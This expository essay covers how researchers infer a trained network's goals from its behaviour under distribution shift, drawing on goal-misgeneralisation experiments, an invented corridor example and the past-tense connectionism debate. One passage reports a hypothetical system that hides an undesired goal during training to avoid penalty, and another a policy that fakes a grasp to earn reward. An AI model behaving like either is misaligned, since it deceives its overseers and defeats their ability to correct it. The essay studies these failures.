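# Whether a neural network's learned goals can be inferred from its behaviour under distribution shift

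## What does it mean to say that a trained network has a goal?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train some networks by reward, which means scoring the network's actions and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Networks trained this way often look purposeful as they cross mazes, collect objects and avoid hazards, so observers naturally describe them as pursuing a goal. That description becomes doubtful when conditions change, because the network's behaviour may then suggest a different goal from the one it suggested in training, or no goal at all.

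### Policies, rewards and shifts

The agent is the system that acts. Its policy is the learned function that maps its observations to actions, such as stepping left when it sees a particular view of a maze. The reward function scores outcomes during training, for instance by giving one point for reaching the food and nothing otherwise. In a common family of methods, an algorithm runs the current policy many times and adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to higher scores more likely in similar situations.

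The reward function affects a network's weights only during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a finished network's actions no longer depend on the reward function that selected it. Engineers could delete the reward function and the agent would move through the maze exactly as before. Systems that keep learning while in use complicate this, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, set them aside for simplicity and treat training and use as separate phases. Training leaves behind a policy that scored well in the situations it met.

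A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a network was trained on and the ones it meets later. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a program that answers questions about weather reports. The temperatures in its training reports average 10°C with a standard deviation of 5, and it then receives reports from hotter countries, with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. For an agent on a grid of squares, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other kinds of shift: a new starting side, obstacles that begin to move, different reward sizes, and a field of view displaced by one square. If the agent's policy has stopped learning, new reward sizes change its score but not its movements, unless the agent can observe its rewards.

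### Three things called "the goal"

People use the word "goal" for three things, any two of which can differ: the intended goal, which is what the designers trained the system to achieve; the reward function; and the behavioural goal, which is the goal the system's behaviour appears to serve, whatever its internal workings.

A reward function can fail to capture what its designers intended. Ngo and colleagues describe human supervisors who rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. This is usually called goal misspecification, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates it from a second failure, in which the reward is right but the system still learns something else. The second failure makes behaviour hard to interpret, because the designers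 can inspect their reward function and find no fault in it. Terminology varies, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use "intended objective" to mean the reward function itself.

*Two notions of a goal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related distinction between the states that an agent's actions aim at and the measure of success that shaped those actions. On this account, agents typically do not learn to pursue reward itself, but reward is still a goal in the second sense because it is needed to explain how the agent acquired its targets. Once training has ended, only the first sense is relevant to what the agent will do next.

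In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a behavioural definition, under which a network's behaviour is consistent with a goal in some setting if it can be viewed as performing that task well there, with no further training. This definition requires no desire and no internal representation of the goal, and it allows the same behaviour to be consistent with several goals at once. Ngo and colleagues use a more demanding definition, under which a policy has internally represented goals if it consistently selects actions by predicting whether they will lead to a favoured set of outcomes. A network could satisfy the first definition without satisfying the second.

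### A corridor with seven squares

Training may do little to determine an agent's goal, as an invented example shows. A corridor has seven squares, numbered 1 to 7 from left to right. In every training run, the agent starts on square 4, and food lies on square 7, under a lamp. Reaching the food earns one point and ends the run. The designers want an agent that finds food. After training, the agent always takes three steps right and gets a perfect score.

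"Go to the food", "go to the lamp", "keep going right" and "take three steps right" all describe this agent. We could tell them apart by starting the agent on square 3, with the food on square 1 and the lamp on square 5.

| Policy | Training: start 4, food 7, lamp 7 | Only the start moves: start 3, food 7, lamp 7 | Everything moves: start 3, food 1, lamp 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the food | 7 | 7 | 1 |
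| Go to the lamp | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Keep going right | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Take three steps right | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Moving only the start exposes the step-counter but gives the observer no information about the other three. A test can differ from training without helping to answer the question.

The lamp, the right-hand end and the count of three are proxies, which means they accompanied the reward in training but may not accompany it later. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise definition, under which a situation fails to distinguish a proxy from the true goal if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. None of the training runs in the corridor distinguishes any of the three proxies from the true goal.

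The general condition is underspecification, in which several policies fit the training data but differ elsewhere. Shah and colleagues describe it as two settings of a network's weights that both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. Which setting training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive biases, the built-in tendency of a network and its training method to reach some solutions more readily than others. In the corridor, the agent, food and lamp can stand in 294 arrangements in which the agent is not yet on the food. Because the food and lamp are fixed on square 7, the network can encounter at most 6 of these arrangements during training.

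Adding a few informative runs may not help. Suppose the lamp hangs away from the food in one training run out of a hundred, and a lamp-seeking agent misses the food in that run. It still averages 0.99 points, so a training procedure that accepts any score within 0.01 of the best possible could stop there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if distinguishing situations are rare enough relative to the tolerance, some policy that pursues the proxy counts as close to optimal. Their theorem leaves out inductive bias, so it doesn't estimate how often real training would find such a policy.

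### Three readings of the same result

Suppose the agent in the last test walks to square 5 and stays under the lamp. If it could have reached the food, researchers would call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that its behaviour after the shift is competent but serves a goal other than the intended one. If it had instead shuffled between squares 3 and 4, they would call this capability failure, meaning that its behaviour is incompetent and serves no recognisable goal.

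The proviso about reaching the food matters because training never required a step to the left, so the agent may be unable to reach food on square 1, which lies in that direction. Shah and colleagues therefore require that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. As a provisional test, they suggest that a capable system should perform well after a little further training, sooner than a system learning from scratch. Without such a check, an observer of the corridor might mistake a missing skill for a preference.

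Assume the agent can step left. Its stop under the lamp still has at least three explanations.

It may have one stable goal, to reach the lamp, wherever the lamp is.

A network may have context-dependent goals, which it pursues only in certain situations. For example, it may go to the lamp when the lamp is on its right and to the food otherwise. Shah and colleagues describe a real ambiguity of this kind in a simple game, where an agent that collects shields in training might always prefer shields to apples, or prefer them only while monsters are present.

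Or the agent may have learned to step right until its square is bright, a response to the training conditions that serves no goal. This habit led it to the food in every training run. In the test it led to the lamp because the lamp happened to be in the agent's path. If the lamp had been behind it, the agent would not have turned around.

All three explanations predict square 7 in training and square 5 in the test, so the observer needs another test to distinguish them. The observer could start the agent on square 4, with the lamp on 2 and the food on 1. The stable lamp-seeker would end on 2. The agent with two goals would find no lamp on its right and end on 1. The agent that steps right until it meets light would meet none and end on 7, against the wall.

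If the agent ends on 2, the second and third explanations fail in the form just given. The first is still not established, because "go to the lamp if it is at most three squares away" also fits training and both tests. Checking that rule would require starting the agent on square 1 with the lamp on 7, and similar rules would need further tests. A stable goal is attractive because an observer can use a single clause to predict behaviour throughout the corridor. Context-dependent goals give good predictions only where the observer knows which features matter, and a learned response gives good predictions near the training conditions but possibly strange ones further away.

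There is no sharp line between these readings. "The lamp if it is on the right, otherwise the food" could count as a single goal with a long description. But if any behaviour can be redescribed as a goal, the description may be uninformative. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap arguably has a behavioural goal, namely to behave like a bottle cap. Philosophers and alignment researchers disagree over whether there is a fact of the matter behind the more useful descriptions. For prediction, a goal is useful if it is shorter than a full list of the agent's actions and still lets us forecast what the agent does next.

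### When the agent does not always choose the same thing

Trained agents often behave probabilistically, ending under the lamp in most runs and at the food in some. A standard way to describe such choices is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which an agent chooses better-scored options more often, with odds that grow exponentially with the difference in score. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to infer what people want from how they behave. For two options A and B with scores a and b, it reads:

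P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(a − b)))

The coefficient β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it gets closer to always choosing the better option. With β set to 1, if two options' scores differ by 2, the agent picks the higher-scoring one with probability 0.88. If the scores are equal, it picks each with probability 0.5.

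The model makes predictions that can be tested. If an agent takes A over B with probability 0.88 (a difference of 2) and B over C with probability 0.73 (a difference of 1), the model predicts that it will take A over C with probability 0.95 (a difference of 3). Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether trained networks have this kind of consistency. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in mazes, then let each agent choose between two objects at a time, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They fitted one score per object to three quarters of the data and used the scores to predict which object in each remaining pair the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Training had not required consistent choices between objects that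 never appeared together, so this is evidence of order in the behaviour. However, the figure measures only whether the model predicted the more frequent choice, which it could do even if its predicted probabilities were far off.

Scores also summarise choices without explaining them. Suppose the agent starts on square 4 of the corridor, with the lamp on 7 and the food on 1, and the two are swapped in half the runs. An agent with a stable goal and a score difference of 2 ends under the lamp 88% of the time in both arrangements. The agent that steps right until it meets light always ends on 7, so it reaches the lamp in every run when the lamp is on 7 and in none when it is on 1. Across all the runs it reaches the lamp 50% of the time and appears indifferent between lamp and food, although neither object as such governed its direction. The mistake is in the list of options, which for this agent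 should have been "left" and "right". Jeon and colleagues warn of the same risk with human choices whenever the analyst has to guess what the options were. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the Boltzmann formula is only one plausible model of noisy choice, and calls for richer models of limited rationality before anyone infers values from behaviour.

### Use outside the tested conditions

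Abdel Sadek and colleagues observe that training can no longer feasibly cover all the situations that agents meet in complex, open-ended environments. Predicting behaviour in the situations it misses depends on which reading of the network's goal is right. Friedl and colleagues imagine that the wind gauge supplying their weather program jams and shows "no wind" from then on. While the gauge worked, a program that had learned to report the weather gave the same answers as one that had learned to repeat the instrument. After the gauge jams, the first will discount it, if it has evidence of the fault, and estimate the wind from other measurements, while the second will answer "no wind" even in a gale.

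How we interpret a failure also affects which fix makes sense. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the consequences of actions and one that scores them. Better predictions should reduce capability failures. But if the scoring part is biased, better predictions could make things worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong outcome. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states.

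A system's goal is hardest to infer from its behaviour when the system knows it will be penalised for revealing that goal. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) compares two hypothetical future systems. One does what its designers intend. The other pursues some undesired goal and is assumed to be smart enough to know that its designers will penalise it for showing this. Both behave identically in training, so a reward for intended behaviour favours neither, and more tests of the kind used in training would not tell them apart. The paper presents this as a possibility and leaves open how likely goal misgeneralisation is in practice.

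## Can a network behave by a rule that it does not contain?

Few English speakers could state the rule for pronouncing the ending *-ed*, but they easily apply it to verbs they have never heard before. Jean Berko found in 1958 that children who had learned the invented verb *rick* tended to say *ricked* for the past tense. Some linguists concluded that the mind stores such rules in a form that speakers cannot put into words. Rumelhart and McClelland proposed an alternative in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), which was that a mechanism can behave according to a rule without containing any statement of it. They borrowed the example of a honeycomb, whose regular structure comes from the forces that balls of wax exert on each other when compressed. A rule can describe that structure, but the wax contains no statement of the rule.

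The same doubt applies to a goal such as "go to the lamp". The argument over English verbs is useful for examining this doubt because both sides described their mechanisms in detail and looked at verbs outside the training set.

### Learning by changing connections

Rumelhart and McClelland were connectionists, who explain learning and thought by means of networks of simple units. In their model a unit is either on or off. Every input unit has a connection to every output unit, and each connection has a weight, which can be positive or negative. An output unit i adds up the weights from the input units that are on:

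net_i = Σ_j a_j w_ij

Here a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off, and w_ij is the weight from j to i. The output unit then comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(net_i − θ_i) / T))

where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T, the "temperature", sets how random the response is. This is the same curve as in the Boltzmann-rational model of choice, with 1/T in place of β.

All weights start at 0. In training, the network receives an input with the correct output, and the learning procedure compares each output unit with its target. If a unit is off when it should be on, the procedure adds 1 to the weight from every active input unit and lowers the unit's threshold by 1. If the unit is on when it should be off, the procedure does the reverse. If the unit is correct, nothing changes. This is a discrete version of the delta rule, which has the same form as a well-known model of animal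 conditioning. All examples adjust the same weights, so none is stored separately.

### The rule of 78

Rumelhart and McClelland illustrate this with a network of eight input units and eight output units. Each input pattern has one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The correct output keeps the first two active units and swaps 7 with 8, so 247 becomes 248 and 168 becomes 167. They call this the rule of 78, and it covers 18 patterns.

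An example with invented weights shows how output unit 7 could follow the rule. If the unit has a weight of −45 from input 7, +45 from input 8 and 0 from the other six, with a threshold of 0 and a temperature of 15, it comes on about 5% of the time when the input contains 7 and about 95% when the input contains 8.

Now the network must also handle an exception in which 147 stays 147, much as *hit* stays *hit* in the past tense. Output unit 7 must turn on for 147 but stay off for 157 and 247, which each differ from 147 in only one unit. This works if the weights from inputs 1 and 4 rise to +90 and the weight from input 7 falls to −135.

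| Input | Correct state of output unit 7 | Net input, weights for the rule alone | Net input, weights for rule and exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | off | −45 | −135 |
| 157 | off | −45 | −45 |
| 247 | off | −45 | −45 |
| 147 | on (the exception) | −45 | +45 |
| 148 | on | +45 | +225 |
| 258 | on | +45 | +45 |

The weights from 1 and 4 now push unit 7 on in every pattern that contains them, including regular ones, so the weight from 7 has to push back harder. That weight is also used in eight regular patterns. The exception therefore has no separate entry that an engineer could delete without changing the rest. Some philosophers have cited this kind of storage to argue against beliefs and desires as separate inner states.

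Rumelhart and McClelland first trained such a network on two pairs, the exception and the regular 258→257, presenting each 20 times. Each output unit was then right close to 90% of the time, but the network couldn't extend the rule to new patterns because it had seen only one example of it. They then presented all 18 patterns in rotation. After ten rounds, the network was also swapping 7 and 8 in the exception, which it had earlier got right, because 17 of every 18 presentations pushed the weights towards the swap. After 40 rounds it still got the last two units of the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it got nearly everything right.

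An observer who tested the finished network on only the 17 regular patterns would conclude that it follows the rule of 78. That rule would correctly predict the network's responses to those 17 patterns but not to the eighteenth.

### Training a network on English verbs

Children go through something similar with English verbs. They first use a few common past tenses correctly, such as *went* and *came*. Later they also say *goed*, *camed* or *wented*, sometimes using right and wrong forms of the same verb in one conversation. They take years to stop making these errors.

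To model this, Rumelhart and McClelland had to represent words as patterns of active units. These patterns have no order, so they broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds. For example, *came* becomes start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. Each triple turns on 16 units, and each unit stands for a coarse combination of features, such as a stop or nasal consonant, then a vowel, then another stop or nasal. The coding also turns on most of the units for similar combinations, so verbs that sound alike share more units and what the network learns about one carries over to the others. The network has 460 input units and 460 output units, connected by 211,600 weights. A separate program that does no learning converts the output units back into sounds.

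Training began with ten very common verbs: *come*, *get*, *give*, *look*, *take*, *go*, *have*, *live*, *feel* and *make*. All but *look* and *live* are irregular. After ten rounds the network did well on them. Rumelhart and McClelland then added 410 less common verbs, of which 334 are regular, and trained the network on all 420 for 190 more rounds.

Performance on the early irregular verbs fell as soon as training included the new verbs. For about 20 rounds, wrong forms with *-ed* together scored higher than the correct forms, which then slowly recovered. Like the preschool children Bybee and Slobin had studied, the network also tended to leave a verb unchanged if it already ended in *t* or *d*.

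The last test used 86 verbs that were not in the training data, with the weights frozen. On average the network got over 90% of the output features right, but a word can have most of its features right and still be wrong. The researchers therefore let the decoding program produce any string of sounds and counted every form that scored at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 48 of the 72 regular verbs, only the correct form reached that score. For 12, both the correct form and a wrong one did. Six verbs had only wrong forms, and six had none. Among the irregular verbs, the network produced *catched* and *digged*, but it also produced *wept* and *clung* as alternatives to *weeped* and *clinged*. A simple list of memorised pairs could not have produced a past tense for any of these verbs.

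### Pinker and Prince's objections

Two years later, Pinker and Prince argued in *On Language and Connectionism* that the childlike stages came from the training schedule. Regular verbs made up 20% of the training set in the first phase and 80% in the second, and the network got worse at irregular verbs exactly when the set changed. With a different sequence of verbs, the same network could have begun by regularising everything and become accurate later.

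Rumelhart and McClelland had admitted that their schedule exaggerated the change, but argued that children learn past tenses only for verbs they already know well in the present, and that children's vocabulary grows explosively at some point. Pinker and Prince checked this against records of children's speech. The share of regular verbs in the children's vocabularies stayed near 50%, with no consistent rise before the errors began, and a burst of new vocabulary did not always precede them. Plurals make the schedule look even less plausible. English plurals are overwhelmingly regular from the start, yet a boy named Adam said *feet* nine times in the recorded samples before he first said *foots*. These findings are strong evidence against the model as an explanation of why children start to make these errors, but not against the weaker claim that a network without explicit rules can behave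 as if it had them.

The untrained verbs are more direct evidence about that claim. Pinker and Prince counted 24 of the 72 regular verbs as failures. For 12 of these, the network offered the correct form alongside a wrong one, such as *mailed* and *membled* for *mail*, or *toured* and *toureder* for *tour*. A more generous count would exclude those 12. But the remaining failures include verbs such as *jump* and *pump*, which adults easily put in the past tense and for which no form reached the network's threshold.

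Pinker and Prince attributed the network's errors to its lack of a variable. The rule "add *-ed* to the stem" applies to any stem, whatever its sounds, whereas the network learns responses to particular combinations of sounds and can fail when a new verb contains combinations that were rare in training or had conflicting results. The rule and the network may produce the same past tenses for verbs like those in training but different ones for more unusual verbs. A network whose only input is sound also can't distinguish words that sound alike, so it gives *ring* and *wring* the same response, although their past tenses are *rang* and *wrung*.

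Pinker and Prince also showed that a system with explicit rules could produce the same mistakes. They sketched a learner that guesses a narrow rule from each verb, merges rules that make the same change, and strengthens a rule every time another verb fits it. To choose a past tense, the learner scores each rule by multiplying how well the verb matches the rule's conditions by the rule's strength. In their example, the narrow rule behind *spoke* scores 0.75 × 1 = 0.75, while the general rule that yields *speaked* scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. As more regular verbs come in, the general rule's strength rises to 4, *speaked* scores 0.8, and the learner starts making an error it used to avoid. We therefore cannot infer from errors like *goed* whether the speaker has stored a rule.

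### Later networks

Some of these failures came from the 1986 design, not from networks in general. In *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* (2002), James McClelland and Karalyn Patterson argued that if regular verbs depend on a separate rule, children should acquire the regular ending suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. The data they reviewed showed instead that people learn the ending gradually and that both sound and meaning affect its use, as one would expect from a single network.

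In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used a modern network that reads a verb and then produces its past tense, each one sound at a time, so it doesn't need blurred triples. They argued that it overcomes most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms. A year later, in *Are We There Yet?*, Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater examined how the network handles invented verbs. Its agreement with human judgements varied between training runs, and even the pooled results matched people less well than an older rule-based model did. Better networks had largely resolved the complaint about accuracy, but whether they generalise the way people do remained an open question. Mark Seidenberg and David Plaut had already written in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents* (2014) that it was unclear who had won the debate, although they thought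 its connectionist ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

### Rules against analogies in a language model

Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Derivational morphology reveals analogical generalization in large language models*, tested the question on GPT-J, a language model (a network trained to predict text). They chose GPT-J because its training text, the Pile, is public, so they could fit other models to the word pairs in the same text and see which ones generalised as GPT-J did.

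They studied how English turns adjectives into nouns with *-ity* or *-ness*. A rule-based model extracts patterns such as "*-ity* after *-tive*" from known adjective-noun pairs, then applies the most reliable pattern that fits a new adjective. An analogy-based model instead stores the known pairs, compares the new adjective with all of them, and picks the ending whose examples have the greatest total similarity to it. Each model came in two versions. One counted every distinct word once, and the other counted every occurrence, which gave common words more influence.

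Hofmann and colleagues then invented 50 adjectives for each of four endings. Adjectives in *-able* usually take *-ity*, and those in *-ish* take *-ness*. When nearly all the known examples agree, the most reliable rule and the most similar examples give the same answer, so these adjectives can't provide evidence for one account over the other. Adjectives in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either ending, so the accounts can disagree about them. For the invented adjective *pepulative*, the rule-based model predicts *-ity*. The analogy-based model that counts occurrences predicts *-ness*, because some very similar words take *-ness* more often. For example, *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile and *manipulativity* only 26 times. GPT-J also predicted *-ness*.

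In the paper's 2024 preprint, Hofmann and colleagues report how often each model's choice matched GPT-J's, averaged over 12 ways of prompting it:

| Adjective ending | Rules, distinct words | Rules, occurrences | Analogy, distinct words | Analogy, occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| *-ish* | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
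| *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The researchers say the analogy-based models match GPT-J much better on the variable adjectives, which overstates the difference. The best analogy-based model beats the best rule-based one by 2.6 percentage points for *-ive*, which they do not mark as statistically significant, and by 4.6 points for *-ous*. The analogy-based model that counts distinct words does worse than both rule-based models on *-ive* and slightly worse on *-ous*. None of the models predicts much more than 70% of GPT-J's choices between two options on these adjectives.

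GPT-J might still use rules for the regular adjectives and analogies for the rest, so the researchers also tested nouns that occur in the Pile in only one of the two forms. They measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that form to the missing one. If GPT-J builds *selfishness* by rule each time, the word's frequency in training should not affect this preference. But for every adjective ending and every prompt, GPT-J preferred the existing form more strongly when that form was common (over 100 occurrences) than when it was rare (10 or fewer). The effect was smallest where nearly all similar words took the same ending.

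Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J handles none of these adjective classes by rule. Their result counts against theories in which a speaker who has a rule never stores the words formed by that rule. But a network could store *selfishness* and also have a general way of adding *-ness* to new adjectives, and both could contribute to its preference. A frequency effect in familiar words would then show that the network stores them, but not how it handles unfamiliar ones.

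Agreement with people on the regular cases does not guarantee agreement on the others. Twenty-two native speakers chose nouns for the same invented adjectives. GPT-4, a later and larger model, matched the speakers' more common choice for 96% of the adjectives in *-able* and all of those in *-ish*, but for only 44% of those in *-ive* and 40% of those in *-ous*.

### From rules to goals

If "go to the lamp" predicts an agent's behaviour in every arrangement we try, we have found a regularity in those arrangements, but not necessarily a stored goal. Weights adjusted by many separate training runs could produce the same regularity, just as overlapping changes for individual verbs produced *-ed*. As in the corridor, we can tell the candidate explanations apart only in situations where they predict different behaviour. We can look for such situations by fitting each candidate to the agent's own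 training data, as the researchers did with GPT-J.

Spread-out weights also do not show that a network lacks a rule or a goal. Pinker and Prince point out that a circuit diagram of a theorem-proving computer shows no rules either, although the computer runs a program made of them. They distinguish networks that implement rules, whose working parts match the steps of a rule system, from networks that replace rules, whose behaviour the rule only roughly summarises. Before its exception was introduced, the network for the rule of 78 was close to the first kind, since anyone could read the swap from its weights from inputs 7 and 8.

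Even a rule that a network does implement may not be a goal. The rule "add *-ed*" takes a word and returns a word, and nothing that happens afterwards affects whether the network followed it. An agent could implement "step right until the square is bright" exactly, with a part of the network for each step of the rule, without choosing its actions based on their consequences.

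## What do trained agents pursue when the reward and its stand-ins come apart?

In the invented corridor, the food always lay under the lamp during training, so a perfect score couldn't show which of the two the agent was seeking. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video games with the same ambiguity, then moved the reward away from whatever had accompanied it. They adapted the games from Procgen, a set of simple arcade-style games in which a program generates every level. The agents received only the screen's pixels. In most of the experiments, each agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, so memorising a few routes would not have been enough.

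### Three games

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. In the tests, the researchers placed it at random in spots the agent could reach. The agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally went past the coin and on to the end.

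In the maze game, a mouse earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the top-right corner of every training maze. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse went to the corner anyway. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large. This surprised the researchers, because going to the corner no longer guaranteed a reward even in training.

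Keys and Chests is a maze in which each key opens one chest, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. The researchers describe its behavioural goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. However, the game displays the collected keys at the top right of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach those pictures. This suggests that the agent tends to move towards anything that looks like a key, which is different from having the goal of collecting many keys.

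Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires training varied enough to teach robust skills, and a proxy that later diverges from the reward. These conditions make it possible but not inevitable. They expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that provide more frequent feedback. Keys, for example, provide more frequent feedback than chests. A shift can also damage the agent's skills, as in the capability failure that occurred when Langosco and colleagues changed the contrast of the CoinRun images.

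The researchers note that goals other than the ones they name could explain the same behaviour, such as the CoinRun agent heading for a tall, left-facing wall. They needed only to show that some plausible proxy fitted the behaviour.

### How many coins would an indifferent agent collect?

An agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them as it moves right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin placed randomly. The agent reached the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a crude policy that chose randomly among three rightward moves reached it in 55.50%, so the agent's success rate alone is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin.

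*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as goal-directed behaviour that earns a low reward, but do not formally define "low". In CoinRun, we can judge whether 59% is low only if we know what an agent indifferent to coins would get.

The trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points could come from a slight attraction to coins, or from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava, which lets it survive long enough to run into more coins. Making the coin invisible gives a better comparison, because it removes only the sight of the coin and keeps the skill. When Shah and colleagues did this in their replication, the agent's average reward hardly changed over 1,000 runs. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline, but their agent missed visible coins somewhat less often than the baseline predicted. Some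 agents may therefore have a weak pull towards coins, which could easily go undetected in 1,000 runs.

Single runs can be more informative than averages. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind the agent. An agent that went to any visible coin would have turned around if it could.

### The actor and the critic

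Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method, in which the network has an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. During training, the algorithm makes moves more likely if they lead to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if they lead to less. The actor and critic share the layers that process the image, then branch into separate parts. After training, the actor chooses moves without using the critic's estimates.

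The critic assigns a number to every situation, so it seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal. The researchers computed its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also measured which pixels most affected the estimates. The end wall had at least as much effect as the coin, although the researchers could not rule out that the coin had some influence.

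The researchers then made the end wall permeable. An actor that sought the situations its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall, or returned to it after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 runs and passed through it every time. In a typical run, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall and fell as the agent moved on. They conclude that the actor had learned "move right" and the critic "move to the wall", although the intended goal was the coin.

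This is good evidence that the actor was not heading for a tall wall. It is weaker evidence that the actor had a goal of its own, because an agent that only favours the "right" button would also go through the wall. A researcher could separate these explanations with a level in which the only way to the right-hand end begins with a long detour to the left. The corner maze is closer to such a test, since its walls can force the mouse to turn away from the corner before reaching it.

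The mismatch could also arise without two competing goals in the network, because the critic makes a forecast based on its training. In training, an agent next to the end wall was always about to touch the coin, so a high estimate there was correct. The critic had no experience of the space beyond the wall. Still, inferring the agent's goal from the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of its behaviour at the wall in all 114 runs. Langosco and colleagues add that such mismatches could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned to value the right thing.

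### Training with a few misplaced coins

The researchers also trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels made the agents much less likely to miss the coin and run to the end, and higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level, which produced an agent that could find coins anywhere.

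These results show that the network design and training method can produce a coin-seeking agent. The original agent ran to the end because its training data did not favour coin-seeking over running right, and something in the learning process favoured running right. The results do not show what the original agent was pursuing, because the new agents have different weights. They also do not show whether the original agent could pick out the coin.

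In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert agent whenever its probabilities for the available moves showed high uncertainty. The agent mostly did so at the far right wall and rarely when it met the misplaced coin. The researchers suggest that the agent may have realised at the wall that there was no coin. A simpler explanation is that every successful training run had ended at the wall, so continuing to play there was unfamiliar.

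Trinh and colleagues then trained a separate policy to decide when the expert should take over. A version that received the screen image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version that received only the original agent's internal representation of the image called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and seemed to respond to ledges rather than to the coin. They conclude that the agent's internal representation does not capture the coin.

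If they are right, it is misleading to say that the agent preferred the end of the level to the coin, because the part of the network that chose its moves had no information about the coin. But the evidence is indirect. Many coins lay on ledges, so a policy that responded to ledges did very well without using information about coins. Earlier layers of the network might also register the coin even if later ones discard it.

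### A definition that includes ability

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation for any learning system, not only those trained by reward. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they require that the system still be capable of the intended task. This difference could determine whether the original CoinRun agent's failure counts as goal misgeneralisation. The agent counts as capable if a short period of extra training would teach it to collect misplaced coins. If it would have to learn to recognise coins from scratch, its failure looks more like a missing skill.

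In one of their examples, the game with apples, shields and monsters, the agent earns a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster. A shield earns nothing, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. The researchers trained an agent on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on runs of 200 steps. By the later part of the longer runs, the agent had often destroyed all the monsters.

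The agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, and it collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step runs. Shah and colleagues place it somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", so neither goal fits its behaviour exactly. Training had provided some relevant information, since the agent sometimes got points for eating apples but never for picking up shields. An agent trained on 100-step runs, which did include periods without monsters, behaved almost identically to the one trained on 200-step runs.

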